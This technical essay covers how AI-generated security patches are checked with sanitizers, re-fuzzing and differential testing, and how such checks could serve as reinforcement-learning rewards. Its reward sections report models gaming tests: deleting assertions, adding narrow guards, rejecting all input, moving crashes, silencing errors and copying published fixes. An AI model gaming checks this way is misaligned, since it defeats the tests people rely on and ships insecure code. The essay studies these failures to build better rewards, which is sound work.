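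The developers replaced the sum with a separate check of each endpoint, so the call returns the ten numbers from 9.9 down to 0.9, as PHP's documentation requires for mixed arguments. The generated patch kept the faulty sum and added a type check that rejects the call with an error.

A sanitizer does not report that error, and comparing the patched program with the old one would not expose it either. The new type check affects only calls that pair a decimal with a one-digit string, and the old program crashed on those calls, so it has no output to compare. Shen and colleagues' comparison with a reference fix would also miss the error, because they compare outputs only on inputs that were harmless before the patch. A tester has to know the right answer for an input that used to crash, which the developers' test supplies by listing the ten numbers.

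Tests for other projects work in similar ways. The test for the data library HDF5 checks the return value of each call in the original exploit, including the one that used to crash. A test for the Python interpreter requires the formerly crashing call to raise a `TypeError`. A safe patch that raised some other error would fail that test, so a few of the 1,250 rejections may be for breaking a project's conventions more than for an incorrect fix.

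Yu and colleagues sorted the rejected patches by hand. They classed 680 (54%) as violating the program's specification, like the PHP patch, 515 (41%) as missing the root cause, and the other 55 (4%) as using poor coding practices. Re-fuzzing would find few of the specification violations. It is more likely to catch patches that miss the root cause, but Yu and colleagues put a patch in that group whenever the agent had edited a different function from the developers. Such an edit may or may not leave a way to trigger the bug.

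A patch to the LLVM compiler shows that a different sanitizer can sometimes settle the matter without any new inputs. The bug was an addition that could overflow a signed 64-bit integer. The generated patch tried to detect the overflow after the event:

```cpp
if (Size > 0) {
    int64_t End = *Offset + Size;   /* may overflow: undefined in C++ */
    if (End > *Offset)              /* the compiler may delete this check */
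        ...
}
```

Because signed overflow is undefined in C++, the compiler may assume that adding a positive number always gives a larger one and remove the patch's comparison. The patch can then work in one build and fail in another. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer reports the overflowing addition itself, so a test that replayed the exploit input in a build with this sanitizer enabled would very probably have rejected the patch.

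Some wrong patches pass even the developers' tests. Yu and colleagues reviewed the 1,702 patches that passed and found 172 that merely avoided a check. Some allocated far more memory than the program needed. Others deleted an assertion or changed a variable just before it so that the assertion always held. When the original crash is a failed assertion, as it was for 40 of the 209 vulnerabilities, deleting the assertion also removes the signal a fuzzer would detect. Together with the 1,250, these 172 patches mean that 48% of the patches that passed replay and the existing tests were wrong.

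More attempts would not have helped with many of the vulnerabilities. For 28% of them, the systems made as many as 30 attempts and produced patches that passed the ordinary checks, but none that passed the developers' tests. For another 31%, every patch that passed the ordinary checks also passed the developers' tests.

### Six complex vulnerabilities and a disputed grade

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports even lower success rates on six recently disclosed vulnerabilities. The password manager company chose bugs whose fix requires changes in several functions, files or code paths. It generated 540 patches per vulnerability with each of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, using nine prompts and three set-ups. Some prompts contained wrong information about the cause or the fix. The company removed 400 attempts in which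 a model appeared to look up the official fix, leaving 6,080 patches.

Of those, 26.0% removed the vulnerability without damaging anything else. Another 20.1% removed it but changed unrelated behaviour, for instance by rejecting valid input as well as attacks. The remaining 53.9% left the vulnerability in place, added a new one, or did both. The share of clean fixes rose to 31% with only correct guidance and fell to 15% with wrong guidance.

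A harness that looks for memory errors would help little with at least half of the targets. Two are flaws in Java software, the message broker ActiveMQ and the framework Spring AI, and a third is in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, which runs on JavaScript. All three let an attacker run arbitrary code without causing a memory error that a C sanitizer would report. Of the other three, the use-after-free in Chrome is well suited to AddressSanitizer, but the harness would have to exercise the browser's file-access code on macOS. The Linux flaw requires a fuzzer that makes system calls to a running kernel. Exim, a mail server written in C, is the most similar to the libraries that OSS-Fuzz usually tests.

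The Spring AI patches illustrate a weakness that 1Password found in more than a third of the patches that removed a vulnerability. The program passes user input to an evaluator that can run arbitrary expressions. Both models often escaped selected characters so that the known attack no longer reached the evaluator intact. A sound fix replaces the evaluator with a restricted one. The escaping patch is safe only if its list of characters is complete, and a fuzzer with a hook on the evaluator could search for a character that the list omits. 1Password reports on its research page that only 17% of patches fixed the flaw robustly.

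The exact percentages are uncertain, and the 26.0% may be too low as an estimate of what well-equipped agents can do. In an October update, 1Password acknowledged criticism that its constraints, which included default tool settings, cost limits and misleading prompts, may have held the agents back.

Grading errors may have pushed the figure in the other direction. According to flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post that cites the full research paper, the two models under test also graded the patches, and their grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time. The graders also treated the official fixes as correct, but the Linux maintainers' fix for one bug contained an off-by-one error, which the maintainers corrected one commit later. Of 783 patches for that bug, 248 reproduced the error, and the graders caught it in only 24. Counting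 the other 224 would raise the reported rate of new vulnerabilities from 4.5% to about 8%. The researchers disclosed these problems in the paper, so the title's accusation of disinformation goes too far, but the criticism of the grading is sound.

The blog post adds that, for the Chrome bug, about 40% of the patches with the right overall design moved the use-after-free into a callback instead of removing it. Graders who only read the code had scored many of those patches as clean. AddressSanitizer would report the error if a test ran the callback at the wrong moment. In its feedback, Anthropic, one of the two companies whose models 1Password tested, recommended checking patches by running them and keeping experts as the final reviewers.

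### Running the old and new programs side by side

Because many wrong patches cause no crash, the obvious next step is to compare the program's behavior before and after the patch. Wang and Meng do this for PHP websites in *Web Application Vulnerability Repair via Context-Aware Fault Localization and Directed Differential Fuzzing*. Many of the applications they studied have no usable test suite, and PHP has no general tool that detects flaws such as SQL injection the way AddressSanitizer detects memory errors.

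Their system, SlicePatch, first replays the original attack on the patched site. If the attack fails, SlicePatch starts two copies of the site, one with the patch and one without. It takes the web address and parameters from the original attack, adds values that appear in the changed code, and uses a fuzzer to generate variations. It sends each request to both copies. A patch must meet three conditions:

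- No variation of the attack succeeds on the patched site.
- The patch causes no PHP syntax errors or fatal errors.
- Both copies give the same status code and page content for harmless requests.

Before comparing pages, SlicePatch removes details that vary anyway, such as timestamps and random tokens. If the responses still differ, it repeats the request and counts the difference only if it persists. Each candidate patch gets an hour of fuzzing on 24 parallel instances, and the model uses any failure as feedback for another attempt.

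Wang and Meng tested seven models on 96 vulnerabilities in 12 applications. The table shows the patches that passed replay but failed the comparison stage, next to the number of vulnerabilities each model eventually fixed.

| Model | Still exploitable | PHP errors | Changed normal responses | Vulnerabilities fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25 | 26 | 1 | 91 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 160 | 337 | 73 |
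| DeepSeek V3 | 271 | 275 | 646 | 81 |
| All seven models | 592 | 862 | 1,046 | 566 |

For GPT-5, the comparison stage rejected 52 patches and 91 became accepted fixes, so the stage stopped about 36% of the patches that had passed replay. (Wang and Meng's similar figure of 35.7% is the stage's share of all failed patches from the seven models, including those that replay had already rejected.) With the stage turned off, GPT-5 fixed only 80 of the 96 vulnerabilities.

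About a third of the 2,500 patches that the stage rejected had PHP errors. A C compiler would have caught many such errors, so the stage would probably help C programs less. The 592 patches that were still exploitable are the closest match to crashes that survive a patch, and for these the fuzzer found new attacks that replay had missed.

The weaker models, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o, account for 94% of the changed responses in SlicePatch's tests, and GPT-5 for a single case. Newer models may change a program's behaviour more often than this suggests, since that was the most common mistake in Team Atlanta's review. SlicePatch could easily miss a changed database record or a fault on another page, because it builds its requests around the page that the original attack used and compares only the responses.

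The comparison also rejected correct patches for two vulnerabilities, in the medical records system OpenEMR and the database tool phpMyAdmin, because some of the fuzzer's requests changed permissions or database settings. A change could succeed on one copy of the site and fail on the other, and the two then behaved differently for reasons unrelated to the patch. Restoring the database after each request would prevent this, but Wang and Meng decided it would slow testing too much.

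A patch with a syntax error broke the login page of Piwigo, a photo gallery. The fuzzer spent its whole hour trying to log in and found no attack and no difference, so the system accepted the patch. Wang and Meng then changed the fuzzer to treat repeated login failures as a failed test. Iranmanesh and colleagues address the problem more generally by recording each exploit run as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive. Timeouts, failed builds and missing harnesses count as inconclusive, so a program that does not run properly cannot be mistaken for a repaired one.

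### Why a correct fix must change some behaviour

A patch that left every response unchanged would leave the vulnerability unchanged too, so any comparison with the old program needs a rule for which differences to allow. SlicePatch allows them on attacks and forbids them on harmless requests. If P is the old program and P′ the patched one, a patch passes when, for every tested input x,

P′ raises no alarm on x, and P′(x) = P(x) whenever P raised no alarm on x

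The rule works well if the alarm goes off on exactly the inputs whose result should change. The table compares the rule's verdict with the correct one in four cases. The customer search is a made-up example of a site that inserts names directly into a database query, so the apostrophe in O'Brien breaks the query.

| Input | Old program | Correct result after the patch | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
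| Record with n = 10 | returns the payload | the same payload | catches a patch that rejects every record |
| Record with n = 200 | sanitizer stops it | reject the record | allows the correct patch |
| `range(9.9, '0')` | crashes | ten numbers | also allows a patch that raises an error |
| Search for O'Brien | database error, no alarm | the customer's details | rejects the correct patch |

If the old program raises an alarm, the rule allows any result that does not raise another one, which is why the wrong PHP patch passes. If the old program is wrong but raises no alarm, the rule preserves the wrong result. In the O'Brien case, a tester could avoid this mistake by treating a broken database query as an alarm, which amounts to building a better oracle.

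The verdict on a patch can also depend on how the old program is built. In the record library, n = 61 writes one byte past the buffer. AddressSanitizer stops the unpatched program there, so a patch may reject that record under the rule. In an ordinary build, the extra byte may do no visible harm, and the old program may return all 61 bytes. A correct patch that rejects the record then looks like a regression. Running the old program under a sanitizer is therefore useful even when comparing outputs, because the sanitizer identifies inputs for which the old output should be ignored.

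A flaw in plexus-utils, a Java library used by the build tool Maven, is harder to handle automatically. The library unpacked archives without checking where the files would go. In 2016 its developers added a path check with the same gap as PDFBox's, and according to Iranmanesh and colleagues they closed the gap only in 2025. An archive that exploits the gap produces different results in the 2016 and 2025 versions, but a tester can't tell from the difference alone which result is safe. Someone has to specify that files must stay inside the target folder.

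### Google's CodeMender

Google DeepMind's patching agent CodeMender uses differential testing and fuzzing, among other tools, to analyse code and check changes (Popa and Flynn, 2025, *Introducing CodeMender*). A separate language model compares the original and modified code for regressions, and CodeMender revises the patch if that model finds a problem. At the time, human researchers also reviewed every patch. Google had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in this way over six months.

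The announcement does not say whether CodeMender fuzzes each patched program, for how long, or whether it runs the old and new versions on the same inputs. It gives more detail about a language model that judges whether two versions of a function are equivalent. The example comes from a project that adds bounds annotations to existing code, such as the image library libwebp, so that the compiler can insert checks that stop out-of-bounds accesses. Equivalence is a suitable test there because only out-of-bounds accesses should behave differently. It would be a poor test for the PHP bug, where the correct patch must produce a result the old function never gave.

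In July 2026, Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, which now attaches generated patches to some of its reports of memory errors in C and C++ projects. According to *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026), the system checks that each patch compiles, stops the crash and passes the functional tests. Google engineers then review the patch, a temporary step during the beta phase. The listed checks do not include re-fuzzing or comparing outputs, so the human reviewers are the main protection against a patch like the one for PHP. If a maintainer accepts a patch, OSS-Fuzz continues to fuzz the project with its existing harnesses, which may reveal a surviving crash, but only after the faulty patch is in the project.

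## Re-fuzzing as a training reward: cost, noise and what it teaches

The tests described so far are used to accept or reject finished patches. In reinforcement learning, the same tests would help train the model that writes the patches. The model attempts a repair many times, a program scores each attempt, and the trainer adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the tests regularly pass a certain kind of wrong patch, the model can learn to write that kind.

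### How a score becomes an update

A common training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares several attempts at the same task. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes the basic calculation:

advantage of an attempt = its reward − the average reward of its group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

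Suppose a model writes eight patches for the record library. Two fail to stop the crash at n = 200, five reject only lengths above 128, and one correctly rejects lengths above 60. If the reward is 1 for stopping the original exploit input and 0 otherwise, six patches earn 1 and the average is 0.75. Each of the six has an advantage, its reward minus the average, of 0.25. Five of them use the same narrow guard, so five-sixths of the positive advantage goes to that guard. If the test also catches the narrow guard, only the correct patch earns 1. Its advantage rises to 0.875, and the advantage of each patch with the narrow guard falls to −0.125.

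Narrow guards are likely to outnumber correct patches early in training because they are easier to write. The sanitizer report gives the line of the crash, and a check placed there often stops the known input even if the model never finds the cause. Shen and colleagues found such guards in about half of the patches that passed replay but failed a later check. This was true for Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 (47 of 87) and OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash (39 of 72).

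*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) pitted attacking agents against defending ones and reports that in 92 of 524 test intervals (18%), at least one other tested exploit still worked after the defender had stopped the original. If the reward had depended only on the original exploit, the defender would have received the full reward each time.

Meta suggested using the tooling around its patch generator as a reward signal. This tooling only builds the program and replays the original input. All 73 of Llama 4 Maverick's patches would have earned the reward, but experts confirmed only five as correct.

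### Checks in published training runs

Much of the work on training models to repair vulnerabilities does not run the patches. According to the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), reliable signals from execution are often unavailable or weak in this field. Among the systems it covers, SecRepair and PairCode reward similarity to a reference patch, while Vul-R2 uses a learned verifier's verdict. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) also avoids execution, because the large datasets of real vulnerabilities lack the build environments and tests needed to run patches.

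Similarity is a poor guide to whether a patch is secure. A check that n + 4 is at most 64 looks almost identical to a check that n is at most 60, but it still allows the overflow for four values of n. A patch that safely copies only the first 60 bytes would score lower because it looks quite different.

The clearest example of an execution reward comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and Université Grenoble Alpes. Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Building*, trained two of Google's open-weight Gemma models on vulnerabilities from ARVO. The reward was the benchmarks' yes-or-no verdict, which rests on building the program and replaying the exploit input. (Some benchmarks also run the project's tests.)

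They compared this training with a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged, in which a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, reads the records of past attempts and edits the agent's instructions and tools. Lbath and colleagues graded those attempts with a stricter test. The patched program had to survive variants of the exploit input, process the project's sample inputs without error, and pass a run with LeakSanitizer, which reports memory that a program never frees.

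The table shows success rates for the larger model, Gemma-4-31B.

| Version | SEC-bench | CyberGym-E2E | PatchBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model and tools | 45.5% | 40.2% | 5.3% |
| Weights trained by reinforcement learning | 57.5% | 53.7% | 17.0% |
| Original weights, improved instructions and tools | 77.7% | 70.7% | 18.5% |

Training on a weak reward evidently helped, since the number of PatchBench tasks solved rose from about three to nine out of 53. The improved tools led by 20 percentage points on SEC-bench, which replays a single exploit input, but by less than one task on PatchBench. Some of the SEC-bench lead may therefore come from patches that only stop the known crash. But PatchBench's bugs are harder to locate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the test.

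Some of what Gemma-4-31B learned had little to do with security. Before training, it ran out of steps or time in 45% of its SEC-bench attempts, often because it kept repeating one command. Reinforcement learning reduced this to 35%. The smaller model, Gemma-4-E4B, learned to submit a patch more often, but most of the extra patches did not build. Its SEC-bench score was 4.8% before training and 4.5% after 3,584 attempts.

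*MiMo-V2.6* describes much larger training runs that include cybersecurity tasks, but those tasks teach the model to trigger known bugs, not to fix them. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) define a suitable reward for repair, which is 1 if a patch both blocks the exploits and passes the functionality tests, and 0 otherwise. They used it to evaluate eleven models and did not train any.

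None of these training runs fuzzed the patched program, so there is no direct evidence of what a model would learn from re-fuzzing. The rest of the argument has to rely on calculation and on results from similar rewards.

### What ten minutes per patch would cost

Suppose each training step uses 64 vulnerabilities and the model writes eight patches for each. Fuzzing each of the 512 patches for ten minutes on one core takes about 85 core-hours per step.

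Replaying stored crashing inputs takes far less compute than re-fuzzing. The median yields of PatchBench's two fuzzing stages add up to 37 inputs per vulnerability, a reasonable number to store. At 50 milliseconds per run, replaying all 37 on 512 patches takes about a quarter of a core-hour.

Both tests also require building every patched program. Zhang and colleagues report build times of 16 to 492 seconds for the AIxCC projects.

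| Work for each patch | Hours per step | Hours over 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes of fuzzing | 85 | 42,700 |
| Replay of 37 stored inputs | 0.26 | 130 |
| One build, fastest project | 2.3 | 1,100 |
| One build, slowest project | 70 | 35,000 |

(The build figures are machine-hours, and a build may use several cores.)

Finding the stored inputs takes additional compute, but only once. At 20 minutes per vulnerability, as in PatchBench, a pool of 1,000 vulnerabilities takes about 330 core-hours.

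Including build time changes the comparison considerably. Re-fuzzing then takes about 35 times as long as replaying the stored inputs for the fastest project, but only about 2.2 times as long for the slowest. Adding a second build for MemorySanitizer doubles both the build time and the fuzzing time.

The totals are large but affordable for a well-funded lab. At an assumed price of 5 cents per core-hour, 42,700 core-hours cost about $2,100. Many training runs are smaller than this example's 256,000 attempts. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) used 40,960 attempts to train a small coding model, and fuzzing that many for ten minutes each would take about 6,800 core-hours. Lbath and colleagues' larger model needed 1,408 attempts to reach 77.7% on SEC-bench, and fuzzing those would take about 235 core-hours. *MiMo-V2.6* is much larger, with about 25,000 attempts per step across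 all subjects. If all of them were patches, fuzzing them would take about 4,200 core-hours per step.

Delay may be a bigger problem than price. With 512 cores, all the patches in a step can be fuzzed at once, but waiting for the results adds ten minutes per step, or about three and a half days over 500 steps. Training can instead continue while the fuzzers run, using results for patches written by a slightly older version of the model. The MiMo developers already train on attempts up to four updates old. Ten minutes is also short compared with the time an agent may take to write a patch, which Lbath and colleagues capped at 90 minutes, excluding time spent waiting for the model.

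### When the same patch passes and fails

Under the earlier steady-rate model, a flawed patch that crashes an average of r times per minute survives T minutes of fuzzing with probability exp(−rT). If the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for a crash, this probability is also the patch's expected reward. At an average of one crash per ten minutes, a ten-minute run gives an expected reward of 0.37.

If a model writes this same patch eight times, about three copies get a reward of 1 and five get 0. Training then reinforces the three and discourages the five, although all eight are equally wrong. Over many groups, these chance differences roughly cancel out. A correct patch gets 1 every time, so training still favours it, but the model learns more slowly.

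Rare crashes are harder to learn from. A patch that crashes once a day on average has an expected reward of 0.993. Even if the model writes it eight times, there is about a 5% chance that any copy fails, so the model usually receives the same reward for this patch as for a correct one.

An old, unrelated bug lowers the reward of correct patches. Suppose the record library has a second bug that the fuzzer triggers once every 20 minutes on average, and the test counts any crash as a failure. A patch that rejects every record prevents the fuzzer from reaching that bug. The table shows the expected rewards.

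| Patch | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Flawed, crashing once per ten minutes | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Reject every record | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Longer fuzzing reduces the incentive to write a flawed patch, but it also increases the lead that a useless patch, one that rejects every record, has over a correct one. In a group with four correct patches, three flawed ones and one useless one, the expected advantage after ten minutes of fuzzing is about 0.09 for a correct patch and 0.49 for the useless one. Averaging over more groups does not help, because the average itself favours the useless patch.

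The MiMo developers faced a similar problem when they rewarded models for triggering a particular bug. Complex C and C++ projects can have dozens of other reachable crashes, and the developers warn that wrong verdicts corrupt training. They therefore count a crash only if its type and its top function in the project's own code match the original sanitizer report.

That rule is risky for testing patches because a patch that moves a crash to another function would earn the full reward. The type check in mruby, for example, would earn it if the fuzzer found the remaining crash in another routine. A model could then learn to move crashes instead of removing their causes. If a trusted reference fix exists, it is safer to run each new crashing input on the program with that fix. If the input crashes that version too, the trainer can ignore it and let the fuzzer continue.

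Developers can also remove tasks with noisy tests before training. For ordinary coding tasks, the MiMo developers run the tests eight times before and after applying the reference patch, and require the same results each time. The equivalent for fuzzing would be to fuzz each reference version eight times, for ten minutes each time. All eight runs would have only a 2% chance of missing a bug that appears every 20 minutes. They would usually miss a bug that appears once a day, but it would affect fewer than 1% of the ten-minute runs during training. Screening 1,000 vulnerabilities this way takes about 1,300 core-hours.

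### Why rejecting input pays

Even without an old bug, a crash-only reward gives 1 to both a correct patch and one that rejects every record. The useless patch is easier to write, so the model is likely to find it sooner. Deleting a feature also earns 1, as Buttercup's removal of the TLS code from nDPI would have.

The bias also affects less extreme patches. The fuzzer might find a crash in any feature that a patch keeps, so rejecting slightly more input than necessary is always safer for the model. A patch that limits lengths to 50 would earn the full reward but reject ten valid lengths.

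Lbath and colleagues' stricter test has the same gap. A patch that rejects every record would stop all the variants, leak nothing and probably process the sample inputs without error, because fuzzing harnesses don't normally treat a rejected input as an error. Their agents' improved instructions tell the models not to remove functionality or just delete the crashing statement, which may have reduced the problem.

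Evidence from ordinary coding tasks suggests that models drift towards whatever the tests allow. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that models trained on test results alone increasingly hid errors by catching and discarding them, loosened input checks and added settings aimed at the evaluation. Accepting more input could help a model pass those tests because they check results. A model rewarded only for avoiding crashes would more likely tighten the checks until the program accepted very little.

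A fixed set of crashing inputs has a different weakness, since it may include none that expose an incomplete patch. Suppose a patch to the record library rejects lengths above 65, so lengths 61 to 65 still overflow. Of the 195 low-byte changes that crash the unpatched library, five expose this patch. If the 37 stored inputs are a random draw from those changes, there is a 38% chance that they include none of the five.

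If the stored set misses all five, the patch earns the full reward every time. In the example with 1,000 vulnerabilities and 500 steps, the model attempts each vulnerability about 256 times, often enough to learn a wrong limit. If the trainer instead drew 37 new inputs each time, the expected reward would be 0.38, and the model would soon learn the correct limit. The model can overfit the stored inputs without seeing them, because it gradually learns from the rewards which limits pass.

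### Cheaper tests and better incentives

The simplest way to reduce fuzzing time is to run the quick tests first, since a patch that fails to build or still crashes on a stored input needs no fuzzing. This saves less time as the model improves and more patches pass. While Lbath and colleagues were improving the tools for Gemma-4-31B, the share of training attempts that passed their stricter test rose from 15% to about 80%. If the share of the 512 patches that needed fuzzing rose in the same way, fuzzing would go from 13 core-hours per step to 68.

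Fuzzing only a random tenth of the surviving patches uses even less compute but weakens the incentive. For the patch that crashes once per ten minutes, the expected reward rises from 0.37 to 0.94. Making the crash penalty ten times as large would restore the original incentive, but it would also make the standard deviation of the reward about five times as high. A correct patch that failed because of an old bug would also receive the larger penalty. Sampling is therefore better for monitoring training than for setting individual rewards.

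Sharing crashes within a group would get more from the same fuzzing time. When the fuzzer crashes one patch, the trainer can replay that input on the other seven, after excluding inputs that also crash the reference version. If three patches have the same flaw, they pass only if all three fuzzing runs miss it, so the chance of passing falls from 37% to 5%. Identical patches also receive identical rewards, which removes much of the noise.

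Build caching saves the most time on slow projects. If it cut build time by 55%, as Team Atlanta measured, the slowest builds would take 31 machine-hours per step instead of 70. But caches can leak answers. The MiMo developers found that building a project with its reference patch can leave behind files that reveal the fix, so they delete those files before training. A cached result must also match the new code. In one of Lbath and colleagues' examples, an agent replayed the exploit four times without rebuilding, so each crash came from the old program.

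Adding new hidden inputs helps prevent overfitting and takes fairly little compute. Repeating the 20-minute search ten times during training would take about 3,300 core-hours for 1,000 vulnerabilities, less than a tenth of the compute needed to fuzz every patch. The trainer can also keep some inputs out of the reward. If patches increasingly pass the inputs used for training but fail the ones held back, the model is overfitting.

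These measures do not stop a model from writing patches that reject valid input. One option is a coverage floor, which requires the patched program to run most of the code that the reference version runs on the same benign inputs. A patch that rejects every record would fail because it never reaches the copying function. The floor needs another build with coverage counters, which takes up to 70 machine-hours per step for the slowest project. A patch can still meet the floor by running the code and discarding the result. Using the unpatched program as the standard would also penalize correct patches that remove a dangerous feature, such as the lookups in Log4j.

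Comparing outputs on benign inputs addresses the bias more directly. Running 100 such inputs on all 512 patches at 50 milliseconds each takes about 0.7 core-hours per step. The human work is a larger burden, because each project needs a harness that records its output and a reference fix that gives the right answers. *CyberDual* (2026) raises the same concern in proposing a reward for models that review code changes. A reviewer rewarded for stopping attacks also needs harmless changes to review, so that it cannot earn the reward by deleting or rewriting code broadly.

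*An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) already applies this principle in training a general code-repair system. A repair earns a reward of 1 only if it passes the test that had failed and breaks none that passed before. The model receives the failing test but not the tests that check whether the repair broke anything. All the tests come from programming contests, where a reference solution supplies the right output for every input, so they are much easier to produce than tests for a video decoder.

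Each added requirement makes a reward rarer. The untrained Gemma-4-E4B succeeds in 4.8% of its attempts on SEC-bench. At that rate, 67% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, and the model learns nothing from them. If a stricter test lowers the success rate to 2%, the share rises to 85%. Each added check can also reject more correct patches. If five checks each wrongly reject 3% of correct patches and their errors are independent, together they reject about 14%.

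Partial credit can help when successes are rare, for example by rewarding a patch for the share of crashing inputs it stops. The record-library patch that rejects only lengths above 128 would score about 0.65 on low-byte variants, so widening the check would raise the reward. But the patch that rejects every record would score 1 unless the output check could cancel the reward. Lbath and colleagues also warn that partial rewards can be gamed and need a separate design for each model's weaknesses.

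Reinforcement learning also discards the most useful result of re-fuzzing, the new crashing input. The trainer receives only a 0, whereas a model that saw the input could work out which case its patch had missed. Lbath and colleagues' alternative method uses such details by having the stronger model read the test output for each failed attempt. The method reached 77.7% on SEC-bench with 190 training attempts, compared with 1,408 for reinforcement learning.

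Another way to limit computation is to fuzz a set of saved attempts once and train the model to imitate those that pass. *CVE-Factory* (2026) shows that imitation can work for security repair. Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at such tasks raised its LiveCVEBench score from 5.3% to 35.8%. Fuzzing 4,000 saved patches for ten minutes each would take about 670 core-hours. The model could not adapt during training to the kinds of bugs the fuzzer misses, but it would still imitate any wrong patches that had passed.

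Human audits remain necessary because some wrong patches pass every automatic test, including about 7% of the Codex patches that passed PatchBench. If experts review 50 randomly chosen patches and find none wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as 6% at the 95% confidence level. That review takes 25 hours at half an hour per patch. Audits should cover both the patch and how the model arrived at it, because a copied fix can pass any amount of fuzzing. The MiMo developers caught models downloading published fixes.

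Tests added after an audit can be wrong. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes buggy new tests that were meant to block a reward exploit but also rejected the correct patch. Running each new test on the reference fix would catch this kind of error before it affected training.
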